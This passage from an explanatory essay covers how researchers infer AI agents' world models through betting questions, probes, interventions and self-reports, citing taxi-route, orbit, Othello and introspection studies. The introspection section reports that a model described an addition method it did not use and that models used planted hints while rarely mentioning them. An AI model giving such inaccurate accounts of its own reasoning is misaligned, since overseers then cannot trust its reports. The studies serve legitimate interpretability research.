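The either-or goals could be useful in studies of people, because they avoid some of the difficulties in the thermostat example. A researcher could offer the man with the cold house a prize for betting correctly on whether, with the dial at maximum, the house will be warm within half an hour on more than three of the next ten evenings. The researcher would then vary the number to find where he switches his bet, and repeat the questions with the dial at its usual setting. He should switch at the same number for both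 settings if he holds the feedback theory, and at a higher number for the maximum setting if he holds the valve theory.

His dislike of waste should make no difference, because the dial goes to maximum on all ten evenings whichever bet he takes. How consistently he chooses should not matter much either. An erratic person will sometimes pick the less likely bet but should still pick the likelier one more than half the time, so the bet he picks most often still changes at the same point. The researcher only has to assume that he wants the prize.

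Recovering a person's whole mental model this way would take too many questions. Richens and colleagues' small environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts in each goal, an observer who halves the remaining range each time needs about six questions to find the switching point for each probability, or about 12,000 in total. Each person in the face experiment, one of the more demanding studies of individuals, did only 2,000 trials. The observer can also restart a copy of an AI agent before every question, so that no answer influences the next, but people remember earlier questions, get bored, and may change their minds about how the thing works, as Bill did when Kempton questioned him.

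Random choices make the problem worse, for AI agents as well as people. If somebody picks the likelier of two close bets only 55% of the time, a researcher would have to repeat the question about 270 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the right majority. The 2024 theorem avoids this by assuming that the observer can make unlimited queries and learn the agent's exact probabilities. We don't yet know how many experiments an observer would need if each query returned only a single action, or how that number depends on the agent's failure rate. Levine lists this as an open problem. For now, the theorem shows that a causal model can be identified in principle, but not whether it can be estimated in practice.

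Somebody who has to bet on ten evenings of heating may think harder about thermostats than he does when he comes home cold, and may work out a theory that he doesn't normally use. Likewise, even a world model accurately extracted from an AI agent's choices between either-or goals may contain information that the agent doesn't use when it pursues an ordinary goal. A researcher could check by using the extracted model to predict the agent's behaviour on ordinary goals, much as Houlsby and colleagues did across their two tasks with faces.

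## Looking inside AI systems and asking them to explain themselves

The theorems in the previous section concern agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. Many AI systems do only one kind of task, and may do it very well with a poor world model. But researchers can study more than an AI system's behaviour. They can read and change every number inside a neural network, and ask a language model how it reached its answer.

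### A route planner with an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained neural networks to predict the next turn in taxi journeys in Manhattan. The training data gave each journey's origin, destination and list of turns, but included no map. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and 96 to 99% of their complete routes were valid. One network was trained only on shortest routes, and 97% of its own routes were the shortest possible.

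Legal turns are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move over 99% of the time, because columns are seldom full.

A stricter test compares two different routes to the same intersection, on journeys with the same final destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a network with an accurate map should treat the two alike. The researchers also added detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The results depended heavily on the journeys used to train the network.

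| Training journeys | Treated two routes to the same place alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes in varying traffic | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the routes that the third network produced. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real street map.

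### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) similarly asked whether a network trained to predict planets' orbits had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. The law explains orbits by a force that is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly.

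They trained the network further to output the force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best summarised its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which depends on one of the masses but not on distance. When they gave the same task to a model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the program found Newton's law every time, so the method works.

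This is a test of transfer, like the one with faces. The network failed it, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. But a network might contain useful information that further training fails to use, and checking for this requires looking inside the network.

### Reading a game board from a network

As a network processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to predict some fact about the world from these numbers. Researchers record the activations at thousands of moments when they know the fact, train the probe on some of these records and test it on others. They often repeat this on an untrained network, because a flexible enough program can find patterns in almost any data.

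A successful probe shows that the information is in the network's activations. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations to represent a different fact, leave everything else alone, and see whether the network's output changes to match.

The best-known example involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board and flip each other's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of the squares players had chosen. They did not give it the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. Using probes, they could determine from its activations which discs were where. When they edited the activations to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves could change to match.

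Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, did badly at first. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, explains why. Li and colleagues had trained their probes to classify each disc as black or white, but the network's activations encoded whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. That label flips every turn even if the disc stays the same colour, so no fixed set of weights could convert it into black or white. Linear probes worked once Nanda and colleagues trained them to classify discs as "mine" or "yours".

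Finding a board in a network's activations does not mean that the network will rely on it for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues (2025) also tested several networks on Othello, and trained some of them further to output the whole board. The boards these networks produced were often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. The networks seem to have kept mainly the information they needed to predict legal moves.

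### Lost with a good map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, used probes and interventions on the taxi network trained on random wandering and found a detailed map. They could tell from the activations which intersection the taxi was at, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Probes also predicted, with 89% accuracy, which intersection a given turn would lead to.

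The network uses this map. In one test, the taxi was one turn from its destination, and the researchers edited the network's activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, also one turn away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the false position. It never did so without the edit, and only 8% of the time when the researchers inserted a random intersection.

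Beckmann and colleagues found that the map Vafa and colleagues reconstructed looked impossible because the network sometimes misrepresents its current location. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, another intersection's pattern can dominate. The network then outputs a turn that is legal at a different intersection. This happened mostly on long journeys when the destination was still far away, a situation that was rare in training.

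A tourist who has a perfect map but is mistaken about which corner they are on will also try to turn down streets that aren't there. In their reconstruction, Vafa and colleagues treated every such turn as a fact about the network's map. They had tried to allow for errors, but the errors they introduced were random, whereas the network's errors come from confusing particular places.

When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of ordinary test journeys with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Under heavy detours, the success rate rose only from 63% to 72%. A weak position signal therefore explains many of the failures, but strengthening it left many others uncorrected. The study also supports part of the original conclusion. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, probes could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, so those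 networks seem to have had poor maps.

Beckmann and colleagues also found a pattern that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations. Another pattern controlled how directly the taxi travelled, from random wandering to nearly the shortest route. In this network, researchers could separately change something like a belief, a goal and a planning method. For the man with the thermostat, we could only guess at the combination of the three. The taxi task made it much easier to separate them, because the network received its destination in the input and the researchers knew every street.

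### An ellipse or a force

The orbit study also drew a reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), which traced part of the original network's failure to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly have calculated gravity.

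Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates for a single planet. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received as input. The table shows how well linear probes recovered two kinds of quantity, with a score of 1 meaning perfect recovery.

| Positions the network could see | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
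| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. The network with a long memory seems to predict orbits as Kepler might have, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve. Its predictions are more accurate because the ellipse averages out small errors, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the network whose method is less like Newton's.

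An intervention, such as pushing the planet, should distinguish the two networks. The network with the long memory would be fitting one ellipse to positions from two different orbits, while the other would need only two positions after the push. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they have not shown that either network uses the quantities they found. They also point out that researchers must know what they are looking for to use a probe.

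### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also learn different ways to do the same calculation. A common test is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 8 = 6. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, describes two methods that networks learn. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle.

In the clock method, the network adds the two angles, just as you would turn an hour hand 10 hours and then 8 more. To do this, it has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

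In the pizza method, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. For 1 and 5, this point lies in the direction of 3, as it does for 2 and 4. For 10 and 8, it lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. On a clock, all three pairs add up to 6, and their halfway points lie on the line from 3 to 9. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the point is on. It can do this without multiplying, much as someone could tell which pair of opposite slices a piece of pepperoni is on.

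The methods don't behave in exactly the same way. The point halfway between 12 and 6 is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line, so a network using the midpoint method on a single circle couldn't find their sum. Real networks use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so pairs that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. A researcher who sees only the final answers might never notice the difference between the methods, but would have a better chance if they could see how strongly the network favours each answer.

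Whether these count as two algorithms depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract procedure, which combines partial information about the sum from several groups of neurons. One can predict a network's answers from the abstract description, but changing how it calculates requires the details.

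### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

John Anderson hoped that physiological evidence could decide between theories of mental images that predict the same behaviour. For artificial networks, the equivalent evidence is complete, but it still may not be enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that calculated XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can calculate XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two combinations that give 1.

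Researchers often explain a network by first looking for a circuit, a part that gives the right answers on its own, and then working out what each neuron in the circuit does. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that worked perfectly. These had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. The neuron detects that at least one input is 1 if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", but that both are 1 if we count only activations above 1.5. The interpretation also has to fit what the other neurons do, but in this network that requirement still left hundreds of possible interpretations per circuit.

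The other common approach starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that correspond to its steps. Researchers test a match by changing those neurons' activity and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network to do several logical tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer neurons idle. More than one interpretation remained even when only the simplest were kept.

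XOR is an extreme case, because it has only four possible inputs and a wrong explanation has very few chances to fail. A language model has to deal with far more, so one might expect most of the rival explanations to disappear. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who believes this should show why. Later work has begun to test it:

- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined small groups of neurons in language models from three families and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.
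- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that researchers who make different but defensible choices in their analysis arrive at different circuits, which are not interchangeable. It also cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, in which circuits with different structures turned out to carry out the same computation.
- *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that the test of matching an algorithm to a network becomes meaningless if researchers allow the network to encode information in any way at all. Something has to limit the encodings they consider, and the usual choice is to assume that they are linear.

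The last result closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any goal fits any behaviour if we assume nothing about how people plan. Looking inside an AI system replaces the assumption about planning with one about how the system encodes information, which researchers can at least test by intervening on the system.

Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. If engineers want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. Uniqueness matters more when someone wants to know how the network would behave after a change that none of the tests included, because explanations that agree on every test may disagree about the effect of that change.

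### A robot with a deck of cards

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) proves a more general result about models that produce the same outputs. The paper is about the simulated environments in which developers test AI agents. The title refers to the philosophers' puzzle of a brain in a vat that could not tell a computer was supplying its experiences.

Suppose a robot has a deck of six red and seven black cards and can see only the colour of the top one. It can move that card to the bottom or shuffle the deck. One simulation of this world tracks the exact order of all 13 cards, which has about 6 billion possibilities. Another tracks only the order of the colours, which has 1,716. A third contains no deck and just records the colours the robot has seen since the last shuffle, then uses them to calculate the chance that the next card is red. Whatever the robot does, any given sequence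 of colours has the same probability in all three simulations, so no robot could find out which one it was in.

Rosas and colleagues prove that merging states that behave alike never changes what an agent experiences. They also prove that, among models built only from past actions and observations, exactly one is smallest, ignoring differences in state names. Repeated merging reduces every other such model to it.

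This second result is encouraging because it shows that researchers can identify the information a perfect predictor has to keep, even though they may not be able to identify its mechanism. The theorem doesn't establish how a network stores that information or what else it stores, and real networks don't predict perfectly. Still, researchers looking for a world model in a network's activations may do better to ask which situations the network distinguishes than to search for one particular mechanism.

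### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

A language model can also describe its own reasoning. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, describes how one version of its model Claude adds 36 and 59. One calculation estimates the size of the answer while another, running in parallel, works out the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95. When researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the units, carry the 1 and add the tens.

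Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic from text in which people explain it, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar account of how people explain their choices. The model may never have used the method it described, whereas a surgeon who leaves out steps when describing an operation did at least learn them once.

The description of the model's internal calculation is also an interpretation, and the method used to produce it captures only part of what happens in the network. But the researchers can test this description by intervening in the network, which nobody can do with the model's own account.

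### When models' reports about themselves are accurate

Researchers can test whether a model can report on its own activity by adding a known pattern to that activity and checking whether the model reports it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey first found the pattern that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters. He then added it while the model was handling an unrelated request and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In some trials, the model named the concept or something close to it. It could not have inferred this from its earlier answers, because they contained no trace of the concept.

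Models' ability to introspect is unreliable and may be narrower than it looks. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, argues that models can detect that something has changed without being able to tell what. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified components inside a model that influence whether the model reports a change and where in the text it locates that change. This is good evidence that the reports have an internal cause, though only for changes that researchers made themselves.

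Reports about ordinary states are harder to judge, because the model may be guessing from evidence that anyone could see. Temperature, for example, is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes experiments in which models reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. A different model that read the same text guessed just as accurately.

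Dillon Plunkett and colleagues found a way to rule out such guesses in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They trained two models to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to the features of each option. In a separate conversation, they asked the models how heavily each feature counted in their choices. The models' reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Models without the training could not guess the weights, so common sense was not enough to work them out.

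Squaring these correlations shows that the reports account for only about 25 to 30% of the variation in the weights. Training could also have given the models a stored fact about their preferences along with the preferences themselves, in which case they were recalling that fact rather than observing how they choose. People can do this too, for example when they call themselves impatient because others have often told them they are.

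Another test compares how well a model and an outside observer predict the model's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the model has some private access to its own workings. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that, in a study of judgements about language, most of the apparent advantage arose because similar models give similar answers. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed. It also reports that when researchers planted hints in a question, models used them but mentioned doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning.

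Asking can change the answer, as it did with Bill. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined models' numerical ratings of their own internal states. Changing a state changed its rating, so the two are connected. But the rating was often more closely related to a different state than to the one being asked about, and asking the question disturbed the state in question. A researcher can at least measure this disturbance by comparing the model's activations before and after asking.

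So far, models' reports about themselves seem most trustworthy when they concern a simple state or preference and researchers have independently confirmed that the report changes when that state or preference does. There is much less evidence that models accurately explain how they reached an answer, so researchers should treat those explanations, like verbal protocols, as hypotheses to test.

### Which human limits disappear

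Several of the difficulties in earlier sections come from studying people and do not apply to AI. Beckmann and colleagues moved their taxi to false positions in nearly 25,000 cases, far more than one could ask of a person. They also repeated journeys with only the destination changed, which weakened the network's signal for its current position 87% of the time. This comparison would be harder to make with a person, who would remember the first journey.

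The biggest difference from studying people is that researchers can look inside an AI system. This allowed them to tell whether a model had a faulty map or had lost track of the taxi's location, which testing it with detours alone had not done. But with the most capable commercial models, outside researchers can usually only send questions and read the answers.

Even unlimited trials do not help if all of them fit both explanations. Méloux and colleagues could see every number in their network but could not tell which algorithm it used. Researchers still have to choose which terms to describe their findings in, as the Othello boards show, and which situations to test. A network may behave differently in a situation they left out.

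In nearly all these studies, researchers also had a correct world model to compare with what the network had learned: the street map, the rules of Othello or Newton's law. Nobody has an equivalent for checking a language model's representation of what a user wants, or of what will happen if it disobeys an instruction. A probe for these representations needs labelled examples, and the people who label them have to rely on their own mental models.
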